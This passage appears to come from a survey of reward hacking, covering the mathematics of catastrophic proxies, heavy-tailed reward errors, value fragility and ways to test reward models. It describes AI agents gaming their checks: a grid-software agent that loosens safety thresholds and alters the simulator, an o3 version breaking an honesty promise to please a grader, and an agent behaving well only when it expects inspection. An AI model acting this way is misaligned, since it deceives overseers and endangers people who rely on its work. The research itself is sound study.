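The proxy is right about three of the four settings, but an agent that optimizes it hard enough will crash the trains. If the agent starts with all four settings equally likely and follows the exponential formula with β = 0.1, it causes a crash 70 percent of the time. The number of settings doubles with each extra switch, so with ten switches, an error in one setting out of 1,024 would be enough to lead such an agent to cause a crash.

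A catastrophic proxy requires more errors if people regard some states as perfect. Perfect states already have the highest possible reward, so the proxy must underrate all of them for the worst state alone to receive the highest reward. When the true reward takes at least three values, the smallest number of errors that allows a catastrophic proxy is therefore the number of perfect states plus one. People who regard many states as perfect can tolerate a less accurate proxy.

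In a second model, the state of the world is a point in a cube with any number of dimensions, and the true reward and the proxy both vary continuously between 0 and 1. The developers sample states and accept the proxy if it is rarely wrong by more than some tolerance. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy can pass this test for every true reward, however small the tolerance and however rare the permitted errors. They build the proxy by adding a thin spike to the true reward, which lifts it from 0 to 1 at a state where the true reward is lowest. After some further adjustments, the spike's peak is the proxy's only maximum. Making the spike thinner reduces the chance that a sampled state falls inside it, without lowering its peak.

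Extra dimensions make a spike even easier to miss. A spike one-tenth as wide as the state space in each direction fills a tenth of a one-dimensional space but only one ten-billionth of a ten-dimensional one. Testing the worst state directly would help a little, since the proxy would then have to be accurate at that state, but the proxy could still peak at a neighbouring state that is almost as bad.

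As with tradeoff proxies, these results show that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues call the spike not particularly natural, and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. A very thin spike is also hard for the optimizer to find. If the policy initially chose states uniformly from the ten-dimensional cube, best-of-n would need about seven billion samples for a 50% chance of hitting the spike. Under the exponential formula, β would have to fall below about 0.04 before the policy spent half its time there. Spikes wide enough to be found in training but narrow enough to be missed in testing are more worrying, and the theorem does not show how common they are.

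### Proxies that can never be hacked

Using a simpler reward generally does not avoid the problem. A proxy is unhackable if it never reverses the true reward's ranking of two policies, even if it treats some policies as equal. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the true reward is not constant and the agent may use any policy, including those that choose actions at random, only two kinds of proxy are unhackable. One gives every policy the same score, which makes it useless for training. The other ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

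The proof is short for agents that can choose a policy by a weighted coin flip. If a proxy is unhackable and neither reward is constant, some policy is best under both rewards and some policy is worst under both. For any third policy, some mixture of the best and worst has the same true reward, and some mixture has the same proxy reward. If the first mixture used the best policy 40 percent of the time and the second used it 60 percent of the time, a mixture that used it 50 percent of the time would have a higher true reward than the third policy but a lower proxy reward, so the proxy would be hackable. The two percentages must therefore always be equal, so both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

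A proxy can fail this standard even if it ranks all individual responses correctly. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and proxy rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0. A policy that gives the best response 55 percent of the time and the worst 45 percent has a higher expected true reward than one that always gives the middle response (0.55 versus 0.5), but a lower expected proxy reward (0.55 versus 0.6). The proxy is therefore hackable, although fully optimizing it still leads to the best response.

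Skalse and colleagues also show that the result still holds when the agent is limited to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, but not when it is limited to a finite set of policies. Suppose a robot can either clean or leave each of three rooms, an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. If the robot can also clean a room with some probability, the two-room proxy becomes hackable as well. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on that proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, while always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic nine times out of ten scores only 0.9 but is worth 1.9.

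A language model samples its words at random, so this theorem gives developers little hope of finding an unhackable proxy for one. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and that developers should validate any policy trained on one before deploying it. But training on a hackable proxy does not always lead to hacking, partly because their definition can count a proxy as hackable for giving a low score to excellent behaviour that training is unlikely to discover. Their example is an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process.

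### Rare errors and limited training

The calculations with the exponential formula assume that training reaches the best policy for the given penalty. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied how training gets there. The usual algorithms are policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of responses that score better than the policy's current average. In the simplest case, each response has a preference value that determines its probability, and this value changes at a rate equal to the response's current probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average.

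In the example with three responses, the base policy's average proxy reward is 0.503. The exploit scores about 2.5 above this average, and the good answer about 0.5 above it. Multiplying these differences by the responses' probabilities gives rates of 0.0025 for the exploit and 0.25 for the good answer, so training initially strengthens the good answer about a hundred times faster. Even without a KL penalty, a short run could produce a policy that gives many good answers and hardly any exploits.

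Shang and colleagues prove more generally that if the proxy is wrong only about outputs that are improbable enough at the start, training on the proxy and training on the true reward produce nearly the same policy for a limited time. The maximum initial probability that the guarantee allows for these outputs shrinks exponentially with training time. The proof covers a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact calculations instead of samples, so it does not give a safe number of training steps for a real language model.

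They also find that training moves away from outputs that score below the base policy's average, so errors on those outputs are usually harmless unless one of them is the best output. Some errors even help. If a mediocre answer is much more common than an excellent one, accurate scores can lead the policy to settle on the mediocre answer for a very long time. Scoring the mediocre answer too low prevents this, and the true reward can rise faster than with accurate scores. An error's effect therefore depends on its size, the base policy and the algorithm.

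### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked in *Catastrophic Goodhart* whether a KL penalty can make up for errors in a reward. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and examine how often the error takes extreme values under the base policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a given level falls more slowly than any decaying exponential as the level rises; otherwise it is light-tailed, like a bell curve.

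If a proxy reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base policy. Suppose that under the base policy, the chance that the error in the reward exceeds a level t is 1/t³. An error above 1,000 then occurs once in a billion responses. A policy that raises this chance to 1 percent, but is otherwise unchanged, adds at least 10 to the average proxy reward at a KL divergence of 0.15 from the base policy. A policy that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 responses also gains at least 10, but at a divergence of 0.0003. If the error followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 10 would require a divergence of at least 50.

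Apart from the rare exploits, both policies behave like the base policy, so their true reward is hardly any higher. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The exponential formula for the best policy also fails here, because the constant Z that should make the probabilities add up to one is infinite.

If the error is independent of the true reward, both are light-tailed and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward of the best policy provably grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks. For example, suppose the true reward and the error follow independent bell curves centred on zero with equal spread. An output with a proxy reward of 10 then has an average true reward of 5. If the error has twice the standard deviation, the average is 2. Larger errors of this kind slow the improvement but don't reverse it. However, when the error is independent and has a much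 heavier tail than the true reward, a very high proxy reward is almost always due to one extreme error, and the output's true reward is no better than usual.

Kwa and colleagues think training may not find the low-divergence exploits. They think it more likely that the proxy reward and the divergence will grow together, which leaves room for the true reward to grow too. They are more concerned about runs where developers keep adjusting the penalty to hold the divergence at a target. The policy can then raise the proxy reward by making its exploits more extreme, and it gains more by letting the quality of its other responses fall than by exploiting less often.

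To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues measured the scores of two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They gave both models 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and also gave Starling 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. Most of the scores followed a bell curve closely enough to count as light-tailed, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1 percent of the time would raise a policy's proxy reward by about 0.02, but the sequence was so improbable that the policy would have a KL divergence of 13.

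The evidence is limited because the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The researchers also measured total scores rather than errors, although light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But when they trained a policy to exploit one under a KL penalty, heavier tails appeared. A tail that is light before training can therefore become heavier once a policy learns which outputs to exploit.

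In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues made the tail heavier by raising the size of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping its sign. With the eighth power, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004. The order of the scores does not change, so the altered reward model gets as many comparisons right as before. Accuracy on comparisons therefore does not measure how heavy the tail is. When they trained a small language model on the altered scores with a KL penalty, a stronger reward model's ratings of the language model's responses first rose and then collapsed.

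### Errors that depend on the true reward

In the example with three responses, the true reward collapses even though no score is above 3 and so there is no heavy tail. The result on light-tailed errors does not apply here, because the true reward has an upper limit and the error depends on the true reward. The only response with a positive error is also the worst one. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this kind of dependence also explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw the gold reward fall in their experiments even though reward models seem to be light-tailed. Outputs with large errors may have features that people dislike.

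Even a mild kind of dependence can stop the improvement. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The error follows a wider bell curve when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. It is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. But a very high proxy reward is far more likely to come from an ordinary output with a large error than from an extraordinary output with none. As one selects for higher and higher scores, the average true reward approaches 1 and stops there. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among the ordinary outputs those close to 1 need the smallest error and come to dominate.)

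Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependent errors more systematically. They model optimization as keeping only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, and examine how the true reward changes as the threshold rises. They distinguish four outcomes.

| Outcome | As the threshold rises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The true reward approaches its maximum, and the proxy stays correlated with it | Independent light-tailed error, heavy-tailed true reward |
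| Benign | The true reward approaches its maximum, but the correlation fades to zero | Bell curves, with the true reward varying more than the error |
| Weak | The true reward stays below some level short of its maximum | Independent heavy-tailed error, light-tailed true reward |
| Strong | The true reward falls to its minimum | The exploit with a proxy reward of 3 |

As the benign case shows, a proxy can stop distinguishing better from worse among the highest-scoring outputs without having led the policy to bad behaviour. That loss alone is not a reason for a developer to be alarmed.

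For bell curves centred on zero, Majka and El-Mhamdi derive a formula for the average true reward above a high threshold m:

average true reward ≈ m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Here a is the variance of the true reward, b is the variance of the error, and c is their covariance, which is negative if the error tends to be large when the true reward is low. If a is greater than b, then a + c is always positive, so the true reward keeps rising with the threshold whatever the dependence. The paper's conclusion that dependence doesn't change the kind of outcome when both tails are light relies on this condition. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the formula gives −0.25m, so the true reward falls without limit as the threshold rises.

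They also give a heavy-tailed example in which large errors occur mainly when the true reward is close to its minimum of zero. The average true reward starts at 1 and tends to zero as the threshold rises. It falls faster when the tail is lighter, contrary to what one would expect, because a large error then requires an even lower true reward, so selecting for large errors selects for worse outputs. At a threshold ten times the smallest possible error, the average true reward is about 0.01 with one setting of the tail and about 0.001 with a lighter tail.

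To rely on these results, a developer would have to know how the errors depend on the true reward among outputs that the base policy almost never produces. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue from this that the strong form is plausibly the default under heavy optimization, because real errors are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome. They also argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The first claim has less support, because the theorems show what follows from each kind of error but not how often each kind occurs, and the work on limited training gives reasons why many errors never matter. The example with three responses supports the second claim, since predicting the collapse would require the exploit's probability and score, which a developer who has never seen the exploit doesn't know.

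## How bad the outcome can be

Most of the failures described so far did little harm. The boat went round in circles in a video game, and the shopping assistant misled simulated customers. A degenerate solution does more damage when the agent controls more and when its reward is wrong about things people cannot do without. Some researchers think a sufficiently capable agent with an imperfect reward would destroy nearly everything of value.

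### The thesis that value is fragile

The best-known statement of this view is *Value is Fragile* (2009) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. He argues that a future not shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". He would welcome a civilization of strange beings with pleasures he cannot imagine, but he thinks one will come about only if some agent with the right values works to create it.

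Yudkowsky imagines minds that have almost all human values but lack one. A mind that lacked boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. He argues that human boredom is a particular product of evolution, and that most possible agents would explore only as long as exploring was worthwhile, then repeat the best option they had found. A mind that valued the feeling of making discoveries or helping friends, but not actually doing so, would fill the future with those feelings alone. A third mind might make real discoveries with no conscious being to enjoy them, although Yudkowsky is unsure whether this is possible. He does not expect such minds to notice a mistake, because by their own goals they would not be making one.

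Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem implies that an agent will drive an omitted attribute to its minimum if the attribute competes for resources. Yudkowsky adds that there is more than one value whose loss alone would make all the others worthless, though he doesn't claim this of every value. Whether he is right depends on how values combine. In the example of the online service, the true reward was the sum of four attributes, so full optimization of the proxy left much of it intact. If it were their product, the same optimization would leave it at zero, compared with a best possible value of 625. Yudkowsky's essay offers examples instead of a proof, and refers readers to his earlier posts for most of the reasoning.

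### Defining a catastrophe

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) mathematically formalizes the worry for objectives that score only outcomes, which it calls consequentialist. Other objectives score the agent's actions directly, for example by how closely they match what a person would do. Because a consequentialist objective scores only the outcome, a developer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but the agent is also free to choose methods the developer would never have considered.

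In one model, the designers choose a proxy reward that scores every outcome. The agent learns about its environment only after this, and it learns enough to find the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The contemporary value is the best expected true reward of any policy chosen without information about the environment or what people want. The primordial value is the best expected true reward that results from fully optimizing a reward function chosen without that information. In their example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random function of its camera images would do everything in its power to produce the highest-scoring images, and the world might end up unrecognizable.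 An outcome counts as catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold that the designers set between the two baselines.

The definition therefore requires a gap between the baselines. The gap is almost zero for a chatbot that writes a single reply, because an untrained policy produces gibberish and a policy optimized for a random score most likely does too. A gap appears when the agent can make large and lasting changes to the world.

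Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. If the agent does nothing, the grid runs as well as it did under human management. Random actions would probably do little harm, because even getting a code change accepted takes skill. A highly capable agent, however, is rewarded for reducing the number of outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. These changes increase both parts of the reward, but they also increase the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

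### How much information a safe reward needs

The designers could prevent this particular failure by forbidding the agent to touch the thresholds or the simulator. Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance. Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information about people's wishes that a proxy must contain if full optimization is to stay above the safety threshold:

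information ≥ (1/p) · KL(threshold ‖ primordial level)

Here p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the probability that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over possible environments. The KL divergence is between two weighted coins. The first lands heads with probability equal to the safety threshold, and the second with probability equal to the primordial value plus half its standard deviation.

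The paper explains the bound with a simple special case that leaves out the standard deviation. Suppose every outcome is either safe, with a true reward of 1, or unsafe, with a true reward of 0. One outcome in a hundred is safe, and the threshold is 0.5. Only one outcome in a million is attainable, and the designers must choose the proxy before anyone knows which ones are. This is equivalent to sorting the outcomes at random into a million groups, only one of which will be attainable. The agent will choose the outcome with the highest proxy score in that group.

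If the scores contain no information about safety, the chosen outcome is safe 1 percent of the time. Raising this to 50 percent takes at least 2.3 bits of information about the group. Any group might be the attainable one, so the proxy needs about 2.3 bits for each group, or 2.3 million bits in total. A comparison between two outputs provides at most one bit, so the designers would need at least 2.3 million comparisons.

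That is a lot of comparisons, but a large company could collect them. The requirement would not rise much if safe outcomes were far rarer, because the KL term grows only with the logarithm of their rarity. If one outcome in a million were safe, the requirement would be 9 bits per group. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure for the grid through two assumptions. They suppose that a single outcome, meaning a complete record of future requests, data and logs, takes terabytes to specify, and that the designers would need to list millions or billions of safe outcomes in case most proved unattainable. No reward model could store that much, since one with seven billion 16-bit parameters holds at most 14 gigabytes.

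The terabyte assumption is questionable because the bound depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how much data it takes to describe one. With a threshold of 0.5, the KL term reaches a terabyte only if the base rate of safe outcomes is about one in 2^(16 trillion). Safe records might be that rare among all possible strings of data, but almost all of those strings are noise that no real power grid would produce.

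The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other, so a reward model cannot generalize. Marklund and colleagues relax this in a second theorem, where outcomes are grouped into categories whose members all have the same true reward. The requirement then depends on how attainable a whole category is. They argue that this changes little, because similar outcomes will tend to be attainable or unattainable together. If attainability varied independently within a category, a category of five million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, would have a 99 percent chance of containing at least one attainable outcome. The factor of a million in the bound would then shrink to about one. Keeping the lights on without hurting anyone is arguably such a category, since it covers a vast number of outcomes and a competent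 operator can nearly always reach one of them.

Fixing the reward in advance also makes the task much harder. In the special case, if designers could wait until the agent had found the attainable group, they would need information only about that group. They could inspect its outcomes one by one and, if they could recognise a safe outcome, would have an even chance of finding one within 69 checks. Marklund and colleagues suggest that one way to reduce the risk is to keep learning people's preferences while the agent acts.

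Finally, the model assumes that nearly all heavily optimized outcomes are bad. Yudkowsky's thesis that value is fragile is in effect an argument for this assumption, so someone who doubts the thesis can reject the conclusion without disputing the mathematics.

### Limiting the agent's capability

Under the theorem's conditions, designers with a fixed reward can avoid catastrophe only by limiting the agent. Marklund and colleagues model this with a KL penalty that keeps the agent close to the best policies available without any information. They prove, in a result they call Goldilocks' Law, that some proxy and some level of optimization pressure together produce more true reward than the contemporary value, however little the designers can convey about what they want. The only condition is some chance that the uninformed policies differ in how well they actually perform. A little pressure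 then shifts the agent towards the better ones.

In the previous section's three-response example, the true reward also rose at first and then collapsed as the penalty weakened. Goldilocks' Law does not determine where the peak lies or how high it is, and the gain may be tiny. It also guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, so a developer with a bad proxy might see no gain at any level of optimization pressure.

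A language model also starts with more knowledge than the theorem assumes. The theorem keeps the agent close to policies that contain no information about the world, which are harmless because they are incompetent. The base policy of a modern coding agent already contains a great deal of knowledge about software. Staying close to it limits how far reinforcement learning can change the agent, but the agent may still have the skill to do damage.

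### Whether reward hacking gets worse with capability

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most recorded reward hacking has been benign, and that developers can usually fix the objective once they see the problem. This is a good reason not to assume that every flawed reward will lead to disaster. It is weaker evidence about agents with real power, because many of the recorded cases come from games and simulations, such as a boat race, where nothing lasting was at stake. Developers can safely wait for a failure there before fixing the reward, but an agent running a power grid might cause a blackout the first time it fails.

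The danger would be greater if more capable agents exploited their rewards more, and Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found evidence in 2022 that they do. According to the summary in Canale's *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), more capable agents often reached a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones. But greater size does not always have this effect. In another study Canale lists, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimized less than one with a billion. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger reward models led to higher gold scores, and policy size made little difference, although they tested only two policy sizes.

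The same survey treats capability and alignment effort as separate quantities. The distinction matters because developers change the reward as their agents improve. A more capable agent is more dangerous with the same flawed reward, but it may also have a better reward model.

### Faces and the difference between sampling and maximizing

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, doubts that slightly wrong values would be catastrophic. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she points out that Yudkowsky's examples remove a whole component of value. They show that losing a component destroys value, but not that a small error would. By the same reasoning, human faces are fragile, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong. Yet image generators trained on photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory makes that kind of mistake, and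 a person writing down human values from memory might too. A model that learns from a large amount of data makes smaller errors, and Grace says she cannot think of a small error in values that would be a disaster.

She adds that people's values differ, and that one person might reach different values depending on how their reflection went. If an AI system's values fell within this range, a future shaped by them would not necessarily be worse in expectation than one shaped by some other person. Perfect alignment is therefore unnecessary, but Grace acknowledges that nobody knows how close is close enough.

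The usual reply is that an image generator draws typical faces, so its failures stay rare, whereas an optimizer seeks out whatever scores highest. Grace herself once saw a generated image with a face of neon green goo. Suppose such a failure occurs once in 10,000 images. Someone who generates a single image will almost never see it. But if a learned scorer rates the goo as the best face, best-of-n sampling with 10,000 images will select it 63 percent of the time. Such scoring errors do occur. Marklund and colleagues cite 2015 work in which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune found images that people could not recognise but that neural networks classified with high confidence.

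This reply weakens the analogy with faces but does not refute Grace's conclusion. The reply applies to an agent that searches hard for the maximum of a learned score. A language model that is trained with a strong KL penalty and samples its responses behaves more like the image generator. Cross and colleagues' proof that nearly accurate proxies can be catastrophic also concerns unlimited optimization.

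Grace also questions whether developers will build agents that maximize anything. Exact maximization is computationally intractable, so every real agent falls short of it, and a system could tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to make it tidier. If strong maximizers tend to cause trouble, customers have a reason to prefer milder systems, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. But developers also want agents to solve problems that nobody knows how to solve, which requires searching for unfamiliar methods. Competition could also push developers towards too much optimization, and Grace herself expects the market to favour more agency than would be best for society.

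### Whether trained agents pursue reward

The arguments about maximization also assume that an agent trained on a reward will go on to seek that reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that training need not produce such an agent. Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that would reliably choose to get the reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without getting the reward. If a robot earns reward for eating pizza, a reward optimizer would skip the pizza whenever it could get the reward anyway. But training uses reward to strengthen whatever computations preceded it, and these may have nothing to do with reward, so the robot might come to like pizza instead.

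Turner later limited the claim to the usual policy-gradient methods, which do not plan with a model of the environment. According to the forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern has objected that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

If Turner is right, the fact that the highest-scoring outcome is terrible doesn't show that the agent will bring it about, because the agent may never look for it. But an agent can hack a reward without seeking reward. The boat in CoastRunners ended up circling in the lagoon without needing any concept of a score, because training strengthened the movements that happened to score well. Turner's argument therefore gives little reassurance about exploits that an agent stumbles on during training, and more about exploits that it would have to work out by reasoning about how people evaluate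 it.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies such reasoning experimentally by measuring how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, the automatic process that scores its outputs. The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, because a capable model may recognise the test if simply told what the grader rewards. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded one style of code and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other set reversed this. The researchers count the model as reward-seeking if each copy follows the grader described in its own documents. They checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks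 it identified the right party each time.

The researchers then applied the method to successive versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved during a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. Their responses to conflicts between other parties changed comparatively little.

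In one test, the model had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to complete a task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards task completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise at close to the higher rate even before it had seen any documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. It became mostly honest once it had learned from them that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task completed.

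This is not quite what Turner denied, because the model broke its promise in order to complete the task and never had to choose reward over task completion. The method also does not show whether a model wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models already understand the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, but he still does not expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

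It is also unclear how general the finding is. The trend in o3 was stronger on some evaluations than on others, and the versions tested were not the ones OpenAI released. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This was a course project on a single model, so it does not overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always have this effect.

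Variety in the training tasks might explain some of the difference between models. Suppose a model trains on 10,000 episodes of a single task. A trick that works only on that task and a general habit of working out what the grader rewards can each earn reward 10,000 times. If those episodes are split equally among 100 tasks, a trick that works on only one of them can earn reward only 100 times, while the general habit can still earn it 10,000 times. The forum post *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy mathematical model, in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant by the end, however unlikely it is at the start.

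Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. This is awkward for developers because adding variety is also the standard fix for a model that has learned the wrong lesson from a narrow set of tasks.

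A reward-seeking model is hard to detect from its behaviour because it acts just like a well-aligned one wherever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model may score well on alignment tests, and that training it to stop misbehaving may teach it only what graders check. On the power grid, such an agent might leave the simulator unchanged in every test because it predicts that someone will inspect the code, then alter the simulator later when it predicts that nobody will.

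## Testing a reward model before training on it

A developer can find many of a reward model's errors before training a policy on it, though each test misses some kinds of error. The least demanding tests need only a file of labelled comparisons, while the most demanding needs a complete training run, so it makes sense to start with the less demanding ones.

### Accuracy at different score levels

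Developers usually start by measuring static accuracy, which is how often the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score on comparisons it was not trained on. Public benchmarks supply such comparisons. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. Most prompts come with one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25 percent on those. The best reward model averaged 84 percent, but it recognised the response that obeyed a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter u, only 66 percent of the time.

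One part of the benchmark also tests the differences between scores. If the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, "red" and "green" are equally good answers, so their scores should differ by less than those of a right and a wrong answer. Otherwise a policy could gain as much by switching from one right answer to another as by correcting a mistake.

A reward model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on high-scoring responses, which matter most because training moves the policy towards them. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2022) trained reward models on conversations in which crowdworkers had chosen between two responses. The models' accuracy on pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold fell as the researchers raised the threshold. They give three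 reasons: good responses take more skill to tell apart, the training data contain few excellent ones, and two responses that both score high usually have similar scores.

Even a reward model with no faults would be less accurate on pairs of responses with similar scores. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people will agree with the model's ranking 88 percent of the time when the scores differ by 2, but only 62 percent of the time when they differ by 0.5. A developer should therefore compare the accuracy in each score band with the accuracy predicted from the score gaps, and worry if the actual accuracy is lower. Bai and colleagues found that the predictions matched their data well overall but became less reliable at high scores.

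Accuracy also depends on which policy generated the responses. The last reward model in the project was correct on 74 percent of pairs from the early models, 70 percent of pairs that included responses chosen by best-of-n, and 67 percent of pairs from policies already trained by reinforcement learning. Its training data included all three kinds. A reward model trained only on the early models' responses would probably have done worse on the other two kinds.

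Developers can also check whether the data for each topic include examples of excellent responses. For harmful requests, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmful response, so the data showed what to avoid but rarely what an excellent reply looked like. Some of the resulting policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure.

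Static accuracy cannot reveal errors on outputs outside the test set, such as the rare exploit in the example with three responses.

### Small rewordings

A reward model should still prefer a good response to a bad one when the wording or layout of both changes but their meaning doesn't. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests this by making 28 kinds of change to comparisons from the original RewardBench. These include paraphrasing the text, introducing typing errors, adding quotation marks around the text and adding meaningless phrases. Since some changes make a response slightly worse, the researchers usually altered both responses and checked only whether the reward model still preferred the right one.

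Wu and colleagues tested ten of the models ranked highest on RewardBench. When they altered the benchmark's inputs, accuracy dropped for large and small models alike, in many cases to below chance. In the benchmark's mathematics problems, every correct solution happened to put its final answer in a box, and every wrong one put it under a heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, accuracy could fall from over 95 percent to 73 percent. A policy trained on a reward model with this bias could raise its score by putting wrong answers in boxes.

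The researchers also trained their own reward model in the standard way. Paraphrasing alone lowered its accuracy by 5 to 12 percentage points, depending on the subject.

This test detects inconsistent scores but misses consistent mistakes. A reward model will pass even if it scores a confident falsehood higher than an honest admission of ignorance, as long as it does so for every wording of the two. The researchers also chose the changes without looking at any particular reward model, and they expect changes designed to cause errors in a specific model to lower its accuracy further.

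### Searching for bad outputs with high scores

A developer can also look for bad outputs that score high, for example by writing them by hand. In an example from Bai and colleagues, a user asks how American presidential elections work. One response admits ignorance and suggests a web search. The other gives a fluent explanation with wrong numbers, including a total of 270 electors (there are 538, and 270 is the number needed to win). The reward models scored the wrong explanation much higher. They had been trained only on text written by language models, which may explain their large error on text written by a person.

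Knowing which parts of an input affect the score makes it easier to construct such examples. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (*Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, 2020) studied a simple game in which an agent moves around a grid and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square. They trained a reward model on images from before and after each move by an expert agent, then calculated how strongly each pixel affected the predicted reward. Almost all the influence came from the image after the move. This was odd, because an agent that reaches the goal covers it, so only the earlier image shows where the goal was.

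The researchers guessed that the reward model gave a reward of 1 whenever it could not detect a goal, and tested this with hand-made images. When they removed the goal, the reward was close to 1. When they put two goals on the grid and placed the agent on one of them, it was close to 0. The reward model had matched the true reward in the original game only because the goal disappeared from view when the agent reached it. If the game contained an object that deleted the goals, this reward would lead the agent to that object.

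Michaud and colleagues found a similar shortcut in the Atari game Seaquest, where the reward model relied mainly on the score display. In Breakout, the display changes one step too late to be useful, and the reward model relied on the ball's position instead.

But these faults do not always spoil the policy. In a version of the grid with two goals, the reward model's outputs were badly wrong, yet an agent trained on them did about as well as one trained on the true reward. In Seaquest, removing the display made the predicted rewards much noisier, but a new agent still scored 540, compared with 712 with the display. Multiplying every reward by a large constant changes all the outputs without changing the best policy, whereas swapping the scores of the best two outcomes changes few outputs but can change the policy completely. Existing methods for inspecting neural networks don't distinguish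 errors that change the policy from errors that don't.

As with Kwa and colleagues' search for high-scoring token sequences, finding nothing is only weak evidence of safety.

### Best-of-n with an independent judge

Best-of-n sampling partly automates the search for overrated outputs. The developer asks an independent judge to compare the responses the reward model selects with ordinary ones, and repeats this with larger values of n. If the judge's ratings rise and then fall as n grows, the reward model is overrating some of the responses it selects.

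A best-of-n test can miss an exploit if its largest n is too small. In the example with three responses, best-of-n often selected the exploit only when n was much larger than eight, so a developer who stopped at eight would have accepted the reward model. Even with a large n, the test can select only responses that the base policy already produces occasionally, while a long training run can make much rarer responses common.

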